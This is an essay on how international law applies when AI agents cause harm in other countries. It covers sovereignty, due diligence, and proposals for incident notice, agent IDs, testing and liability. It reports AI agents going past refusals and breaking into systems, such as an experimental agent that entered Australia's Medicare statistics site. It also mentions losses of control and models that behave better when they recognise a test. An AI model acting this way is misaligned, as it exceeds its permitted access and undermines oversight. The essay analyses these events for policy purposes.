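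States disagree over whether sovereignty is a rule that a break-in to a computer system can violate. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that no specific rule protects sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on intervention. On that view, sovereignty is a principle that explains other rules, and a quiet break-in may breach none of them. Ireland considers respect for sovereignty an obligation in its own right, and thinks that interference with data can breach it. *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Kułaga, 2024) divides states' views into three models: sovereignty as an international authority, as only a principle, and as more than a principle.

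The US said in 2021 that cyber operations may violate international law "in certain circumstances", but it does not accept sovereignty as an independent rule. This leaves it freer to carry out low-level intrusions in other countries. A Lawfare essay explains why this could backfire. A country with the best hackers benefits from having few limits on them, but if rivals catch up, it will want protection from the same kind of intrusions.

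According to *International Law and Cyberspace* (Visek, 2025), the US has expected states to settle the question through their practice, meaning what they do because they believe the law requires it. This could take a long time because governments that accuse others of hacking seldom say which rule the hackers broke.

The ban on intervention is much more widely accepted. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ defined forbidden intervention as coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. If a foreign ministry's AI agent altered the vote count in another country, that would clearly break the ban.

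Persuasion is harder to classify. The false stories about Moldova's president were meant to change voters' minds, and most voters remained free to ignore them. Some lawyers argue that secret, large-scale deception can also take away a free choice, but few states have clearly accepted this. Most of the influence campaigns Anthropic exposed would therefore probably not count as coercion, even if investigators proved that a government ordered them.

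### Can a state violate sovereignty by accident?

The agent incidents of 2026 involved companies. In *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), published on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, the legal scholar Tsvetelina van Benthem instead imagines a state that uses an AI model to defend its networks. The model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty, which nobody wanted or knew about and perhaps nobody could have predicted. She asks whether the rule against such interference has a mental element, such as intent or knowledge, that would excuse the state.

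Van Benthem assumes that sovereignty is a binding rule and looks for its elements in states' published positions. The question of intent hardly arises for a government that rejects the rule.

There are good reasons not to require intent. The 2001 articles contain no general requirement of fault and leave the matter to each rule. States also treat accidental border crossings as their responsibility. When about 170 Swiss soldiers lost their way and marched into Liechtenstein in 2007, Switzerland apologised, although an apology doesn't prove that it had broken the law.

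AI strengthens the case against requiring intent. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) points out that opaque, autonomous systems make mental states difficult and sometimes impossible to determine, and argues for judging states by effects and foreseeability instead. A rule that depended on intent would also reward a government for giving its AI agents vague instructions and not asking what they did.

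On the other hand, a rule that requires no mental element, such as intent, could make a state responsible for behaviour that no careful operator could have prevented. It might also turn a software fault into a diplomatic crisis. A state that suffers a wrongful act may respond with countermeasures, which would otherwise be illegal. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* warns that leaders with only minutes to decide could mistake an accident for an attack.

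Foreseeability seems the best compromise, but much depends on what a state has to foresee. Hardly anyone could have predicted that a question about skin medicines would lead to a break-in at a Medicare site. But after the incidents of 2026, any government can foresee that an agent with internet access may try to get past a refusal. If a state only has to foresee that general risk, most future violations will be foreseeable. Lawyers are having a similar debate about armed force. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) asks whether a state's responsibility under the UN Charter's ban on force depends on its intention or only on what it did.

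### The duty to prevent harm

Due diligence avoids much of this difficulty because it concerns the state's own failure to act, even when the harmful conduct is someone else's.

The *Corfu Channel* case is again the starting point. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never determined who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not "allow knowingly" its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

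*Trail Smelter*, an arbitration between the United States and Canada, is closer to the case of an AI company. Sulphur fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes damage by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada had to pay for the damage a private company did to private landowners across the border. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration in advance, and the fumes came from a single, known smelter.

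In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the ICJ applied the duty to climate change, a much more complicated problem. It said that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. It called the standard of due diligence "stringent". What a particular state must do depends on factors such as its resources, the available science and the seriousness of the risk. The court also rejected the idea that a state escapes responsibility merely because many others contributed to the harm.

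The opinion helps the argument for a duty concerning AI agents, because they too are private, widespread and hard to trace to a single source. But it isn't binding, and it relied on a long history of environmental treaties and judgments, which has no equivalent for computer networks.

According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 07*, it is controversial whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have treated it as a voluntary norm of responsible behaviour, even though Canada once paid for the damage from the smelter's fumes. Other states, including Germany and the Netherlands, consider it a legal duty.

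A state may also lack the information it needs to meet the duty. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two(ish) Weeks in Review* (2026) summarises an argument by Cedric Pfeiler about autonomous ships. The country where a ship is registered must supervise it, but the ship's data may be on servers abroad, and foreign data laws can override private contracts that promise access. Pfeiler concludes that the states involved have to make arrangements with one another. AI agents create the same problem on a larger scale. A US regulator investigating the wholesaler's order would need records from Ireland and Singapore.

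### Applying the rules to the Medicare breach

The table assumes that Australia complained to the United States, where OpenAI is based.

| Rule | What Australia would have to show | What happened | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The US government ran, directed, controlled or adopted the agent's conduct | Nobody has suggested that it did | Very little |
| Sovereignty | A state infringed Australia's territory or interfered with its government | The agent ran commands and created a small test file on a government server | Whether this would be enough if a state had done it, and whether intent matters |
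| Non-intervention | A state coerced Australia on a matter it may decide freely | The agent was looking for a spending figure | Very little |
| Due diligence | The US knew or should have known of a serious risk and did not take reasonable steps | No published evidence shows that Washington knew in June, and the damage was minor | Whether the duty binds states online, and how much knowledge and harm it requires |

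The claim of a sovereignty violation fails because the agent's actions cannot be attributed to a state, so Australia could not test the harder questions. If a US government agency had run the agent, the result would depend largely on which view of the law was right. Interference with data on a government server could be a violation under Ireland's position but probably not under Britain's. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual would look for some harmful effect in Australia, and a test file in a statistics portal that kept running is a very small one. Some scholars think that entering the server would be enough for a violation.

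Due diligence is the only rule that could realistically apply to the United States, and even it was unlikely to apply in June. The Hugging Face attack had not happened yet, and OpenAI says it did not know about the Medicare breach until August. Even if OpenAI had known earlier, its knowledge would not automatically have counted as the government's.

The argument would be stronger for a breach today, because the US government now knows about the Hugging Face attack, the Australian cases and California's allegation of more than 80 losses of control. If another training run damaged a foreign hospital next year, the US could hardly claim it had no warning, and the harm would be much greater than in the Medicare case.

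Australia would still have trouble finding a court to hear its claim. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states consent, and in 1985 the United States announced that it was withdrawing its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Countermeasures are lawful only in response to a breach, so Australia would take a risk by adopting them on such a weak claim. It can always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing to buy OpenAI's products. The AI safety law Australia plans for 2027 is more promising, because it can bind any company that wants to do business there.

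### Is due diligence too vague to use?

Dias's legal position for the Partnership on AI is firmer on some state duties than on others. In the Just Security essay, Dias says firmly that international law forbids states from using agents to violate sovereignty or intervene coercively abroad, and that it protects agents that carry out government functions, such as health care, from foreign states. But Dias says only that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care over the agents they allow others to develop and deploy on their territory. If this duty exists, Dias thinks it covers malfunctions as well as misuse, and harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as to foreign states.

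*Trail Smelter* supports the last point, because the victims in that case were private landowners. The essay also concedes that the system is weak. No central body enforces international law, the UN Security Council is often paralysed, and companies' human rights commitments are voluntary.

Critics can object that "reasonable steps" gives a government almost no guidance. It might mean licensing large training runs, keeping them off the live internet or making companies warn victims within a few days. A state could publish a voluntary code and claim to have met the duty. In *Due Diligence and AI*, Coco and Dias describe AI decisions as often unpredictable or inexplicable, which makes it even harder to say which precaution would have prevented a particular act.

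The duty is vague, but so is negligence, which national courts have applied for generations. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal started from a general principle and went on to require instruments at the smelter and limit the smelter's sulphur emissions according to conditions. It could do this because both governments had given it the power to decide. No such tribunal exists for AI agents, and that is a more serious problem than the wording of the duty.

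The objection that due diligence does not bind states online is harder to answer. Dias can reasonably reply that the *Corfu Channel* principle covers every use of a state's territory, and that states that want an exception for computers should have to justify it. But international custom depends on what states accept as law, and several states with advanced AI or cyber capabilities have not accepted due diligence as a binding duty online.

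Even states that accept the duty disagree about how much a government has to find out. If a government only has to act on what it knows, it can limit its obligations by not asking AI companies about their incidents. In its climate opinion, by contrast, the ICJ expects states to inform themselves about the risks, but nobody has yet applied that standard to a company's training runs.

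## The argument for international rules, premise by premise

Existing law gives the victims of a foreign AI agent few practical remedies, and states disagree about whether they have to prevent such harm at all. A gap in the law doesn't justify new international rules by itself, since some gaps aren't worth filling. The argument for rules needs four premises:

1. AI agents cause serious enough harm in other countries.
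2. The affected country often can't prevent or repair the harm alone.
3. The country where the agent comes from has too little reason, or too little knowledge, to prevent it.
4. International rules would work better than the alternatives.

Such rules could range from a duty to warn a foreign ministry about a break-in to a UN agency that licenses models. The premises are much easier to defend as an argument for the duty to warn than as an argument for the licensing agency.

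### Is the harm serious enough?

Sceptics can point out that the known cross-border break-ins that nobody ordered did little damage. Australia's prime minister called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor, and nobody has shown that an agent cut off another country's electricity or decided its election. Deliberate misuse has done more harm, such as the theft of over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority. But a spy agency that ignores the criminal law of the countries it targets would presumably ignore an international rule about AI agents too.

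Supporters reply that the harm could become much worse. In June 2026 a UN scientific panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because their makers have to answer for them (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But the comparison with aviation also supports opponents of international rules, because many aviation rules came out of investigations of fatal crashes, and investigators have so far had very few serious AI agent accidents to learn from.

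The evidence is good enough to justify rules that place a small burden on companies. Reporting a break-in might take a company a few days of staff time, and the benefit of discovering a single theft of medical files sooner could outweigh the work of years of such reports. Licensing every large training run would be a much larger burden, and its supporters would have to rely mainly on forecasts.

### What can a country do alone?

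A country can start by fixing its own computers. Australia's Medicare statistics site let an agent in without a password, and closing that hole didn't require a treaty. Britain is taking this approach after a November attack on its work and pensions ministry. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had apparently enabled the attack. A bill will tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

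These measures also work against human attackers, so they are worth taking whatever other countries agree to. But few countries can spend that much. Guterres said in November that countries have unequal ability to address the dangers of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Better computer security also can't prevent harm that doesn't involve a break-in. It can't stop a fall in share prices from spreading between exchanges, or correct an error in a medical chatbot built on a foreign model.

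Even a rich country may not know that its systems need repair. Services Australia apparently did not know that anyone had been inside its site until it saw OpenAI's email 12 weeks later. The Medicare case supports this premise mainly for detection, because Australia could have prevented the breach and was able to repair the site, but it depended on a foreign company to tell it about the breach.

### A safeguard that costs 10 million

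Suppose a safeguard would cost AI developers in one country $10 million a year and prevent $40 million in expected harm. Only 15% of that harm, or $6 million, would occur in that country.

Gain if everyone's losses count: 40 − 10 = $30 million

Gain if only losses at home count: 6 − 10 = −$4 million

A government that counts only its own country's losses would decline the safeguard, even though it is clearly worth having. A government need not be callous to make this choice. Guterres himself said in September that a government's first responsibility is to protect its own citizens (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

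The affected countries could offer to pay. The safeguard would save them $34 million, and a little over $4 million would be enough to persuade the government. But if 17 countries would each save $2 million, none of them would pay the $4 million alone, and each might wait for the others. An international agreement could solve this problem.

Several things weaken the result, because the government is only $4 million short of a reason to act:

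- **Liability.** If foreign victims could recover 12% of their losses from the developers, about $4.1 million of the harm abroad would become a cost at home, and the safeguard would pay for itself.
- **Trade.** The same is true if incidents would cost the developers more than $4 million in profits from foreign customers.
- **Foreign market rules.** If the EU required the safeguard for every model sold there, developers might adopt it for all their customers. This works less well for training runs, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.
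- **Reputation.** OpenAI apologised to Australia and cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, though no international rule required it to. But it did so after the breach, and for a country where it wants to do business.

The 15% share is also an assumption, and it may be too low for the United States, which had about 40% of the openly reachable tool servers in Censys's count. If harm were distributed in the same way, about $16 million of the $40 million would fall on Americans. The US government would then want the safeguard out of self-interest alone, as it would with any home share above 25%. Real harm won't follow the location of servers exactly, but the attack on Hugging Face shows that American agents can hurt American companies too. A government probably has less reason to require the safeguard if its country is small and hosts a large developer, or if the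 agents mostly affect people abroad, such as those that write political posts in a foreign language.

The lack of knowledge is a more general problem. Suppose the US government sees reports of only half the incidents and so estimates the total harm at $20 million. It would then estimate its own 40% share at $8 million and turn down a safeguard that is in its interest.

A home government can act quickly when it wants to, as the US did when it briefly suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the suspension confirmed Europe's worries about depending on American AI. A government could use this power to protect foreigners from a dangerous model, but it can also cut them off from a model they use to find holes in their own software.

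### Would international rules work better?

The most powerful opponent of international rules is the US government. President Donald Trump told the UN in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, as Global Times reported in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also said the US would encourage AI and not rein it in. That month he brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Leading figures in the industry, including executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go at full speed.

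There are serious reasons to distrust central control. A treaty takes years to negotiate and is hard to amend, and one signed in early 2025 would probably not have covered agents that leave a training run to look for an answer. A country that follows the rules could also fall behind one that only pretends to. But these objections apply much less to an agreement between two governments to tell each other about break-ins, because neither would control the other's AI.

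Other opponents prefer national law. A national regulator can fine a company, and parliament can correct a bad rule within a year or two. Different countries can also try different rules and see which work. Guterres argues that a patchwork of rules would raise costs, weaken safety and widen divides between countries (Islands Business' *AI governance redefined to make human oversight count*). He is probably right about costs, but the effect on safety is less clear. Companies may follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere, while a single global rule might be as weak as its most reluctant signatory wanted. National law is limited, though, when a foreign developer has very few customers in a country, because that country then has little to threaten it with.

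Technical safeguards are another alternative, and they prevent harm instead of dealing with it afterwards. An agent with no internet connection can't enter a foreign website. Safeguards are less certain to work for agents that need a connection. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Rules and safeguards are also compatible, since a rule may be what makes a company install the safeguard.

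Some countries want international rules but fear that a few powers will write them. At a summit in Barbados in November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Expensive compulsory tests could easily shut out a new developer in a poor country while barely affecting a large American one. Guterres said in Shanghai in July that a handful of countries or companies must not govern AI (UN News' *Guterres*, 2026). Having no rules wouldn't solve the problem, because the companies and their home governments would then make the decisions.

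Whether rules would do better therefore depends on which rules. Four kinds of remedy have received the most attention.

### Prompt notice to affected countries

A developer that learns its agent has entered a non-public system in another country would have to tell the system's owner and a contact in that country's government within, say, 72 hours. Two countries could adopt this rule without waiting for others. The developer's home state would impose the duty, and the other state would provide a monitored contact address.

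With such a rule, OpenAI would have told Services Australia about the Medicare breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. That would still have been eight weeks after the break-in, because OpenAI had not noticed it sooner. A deadline that starts when the company finds out also gives it a reason not to look, so the rule would have to require the company to search its records regularly.

Notice could fail in other ways. If companies had to report every odd request, the few serious reports might get lost among thousands of trivial ones. A company may also fear that its report will be used against it in court. And a government might forbid its companies to tell a hostile state about a weakness that the government's own spies could use.

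Some laws already require reports about AI incidents or cyberattacks, but they were not written for this purpose.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Would it have covered the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office and national authorities | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under a voluntary code | No, because the breach was outside the EU; an unreleased model might escape the duty anyway |
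| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not, because it mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models, to the state | 72 hours | Doubtful, because it is aimed at very severe harm |
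| Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, not yet law | Essential services and some of their suppliers, to British authorities | 24 hours for serious attacks | No, because the duty falls on the organisation attacked |

The EU's law comes closest to a duty to notify the affected side, because it requires foreign developers to report to European officials. California's law allows the state to share reports with the federal government but doesn't provide for telling other countries. Neither law would help an Australian hospital unless an official in Brussels or Sacramento chose to get in touch.

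### Identifying agents and keeping records

Notice works only if the developer knows what its agent did and is willing to say so. With identification, the affected side could find the responsible company on its own. Chan and colleagues compare their idea of identity binding to the number plates and registries that connect a car to its driver. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only to someone with a legal reason to ask. Chan and colleagues also propose certificates that describe an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has, and an agent ID that holds this information.

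An ID also needs to be linked to a record of the agent's activity. If Library and Archives Canada could show that a particular agent had attacked its site at a particular time, the developer would need a log of the agent's tool calls to confirm the attack and explain what the agent had been asked to do. In the actual case, nobody has publicly established who ran those agents, and even the link between OpenAI and the requests to the UN trade site is still an inference.

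IDs would require many more parties to agree than notice would, because an ID is of little use if websites can't read it. Chan and colleagues contrast IDs with rollbacks and with oversight layers, which let a person intervene in an agent's actions. Both are useful even if few companies adopt them.

The Canadian case also shows how identification could fail. The agents reached the agency through a Portuguese web archive, so the agency would have seen their IDs only if the archive had passed them on. Chan and colleagues note that identity data attached to content can be stripped and that watermarks may be removable. An agent trying to get around a refusal might leave its ID off, so the developer's network should attach it, outside the agent's control. Criminals who run open models on their own machines would not register. A badly designed registry could also let governments track what ordinary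 people ask their agents to do.

### Shared testing

Countries could agree on how to test models and accept one another's results. In his November speech to the Security Council, Guterres called for common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Governments with testing institutes would have to agree on the tests, and developers would have to give them access to their models. Other countries could use the results without building their own institutes, which makes this remedy attractive to poorer countries if they trust the testers.

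A useful test for harm abroad would be simple. The tester would give an agent a dull research question, put the answer on a blocked page of a copied government website, and watch what the agent does. If OpenAI's experimental model had taken such a test in May 2026, it might well have tried to break in, and the company could have disconnected its research environments before the Medicare breach.

But a test before release would have come too late or not at all, because the Medicare agent ran on a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Testing would have to begin during development, when companies are most secretive. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and testing a model reveals little about the set-up around it. A testing partner's error gave Claude models the internet connection that let them reach real companies, and no test of the models would have found that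 error.

### Paying for the harm

Compensation helps when the other remedies have failed. Tran looks for lessons in three existing kinds of scheme.

The operator of a nuclear reactor is liable for an accident even if it did nothing wrong, and all claims go to the operator. The Paris Convention, a 1960 nuclear treaty, now provides money in layers: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together, or €1.5 billion in all. Such rules can help an industry as well as its victims. American companies were reluctant to build reactors until a 1957 law combined strict liability with insurance and a government guarantee.

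Under the nuclear model, Australia could have claimed its staff costs from the Medicare breach from OpenAI without proving negligence. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it would have been the obvious company to hold liable. The children's medicine example is harder because, as Tran points out, the firms that adapt a model are often too small to pay for a disaster, while a developer abroad may not control what they do with it. Germany and Austria objected to the nuclear rule because it lets other careless parties escape liability. Nuclear claims also go to courts in the country where the accident happened. For an agent, that might mean the country where it ran, which would send Australia back to an American court.

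During the COVID-19 pandemic, Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF set up schemes that compensated people injured by vaccines regardless of who was at fault, even in war zones and countries with weak courts. A similar fund could pay a clinic whose records a foreign AI agent had deleted. Willing donors could start it, so fewer states would have to agree. But vaccines protect everyone, while AI companies mostly work for profit. Tran warns that if public money is used, taxpayers could end up covering the losses while the companies keep the profits.

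In finance, the International Monetary Fund can coordinate an emergency response before anyone has settled who caused a crisis. For a similar arrangement to cover AI agents, states would have to commit money and authority in advance. No known agent incident has been large enough to need such a response, though a collapse across several markets might be.

These schemes would give developers different incentives to buy the $10 million safeguard. If developers had to pay for the $34 million in harm abroad, they would buy the safeguard. If a taxpayer-funded scheme paid the victims, developers would have no more reason to buy it than before. Requiring companies with more incidents to contribute more to the fund would restore some of the incentive.

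All the schemes need a definition of an "AI incident", and governments with large AI industries would want a narrow one. Tran also doubts that the United States and China could agree on liability while they compete over the technology. Countries may instead split between separate treaties, as they did over nuclear liability. Until the late 1980s, members of the Paris Convention and members of a separate UN treaty did not recognise each other's claims, and China joined neither.

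### Where the proposals stood in early December 2026

The UN has two new bodies for AI, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and neither makes binding rules. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms, and published its first assessment on 1 July (UN News' *‘The science is here’*, 2026). Euronews (2026) quotes an objection that the panel was "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate". Governments met in Geneva a few days after the assessment for the first Global Dialogue, and will meet again in New York in 2027. GDN Online reported that the Geneva meeting was never meant to produce a treaty.

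On 23 November, in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which would include failed break-ins like those at the Australian health institute.

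A year is very little time to reach an international agreement. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures called for one on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). With less than a month left, there was still no agreement. In September 2026, more than 20 leaders made a similar appeal, asking for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

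The Paris Call of 9 November deals most directly with harm abroad. Six countries and ten companies signed it on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The version that the Government of the Netherlands published a day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". Developers promise to be able to shut models down during training and internal use, which is when many of the 2026 incidents happened.

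The signatories promise less on giving notice of incidents. They see value in sharing timely information about serious ones, but commit only to exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks force. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

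Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. Under it, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, independent experts could check how developers manage risks, and bad actors would be kept from using AI. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Unlike the Paris Call, the compact would go to a group that includes both the United States and China. The G20 normally works by consensus, so either country could block it or insist on a weaker text.
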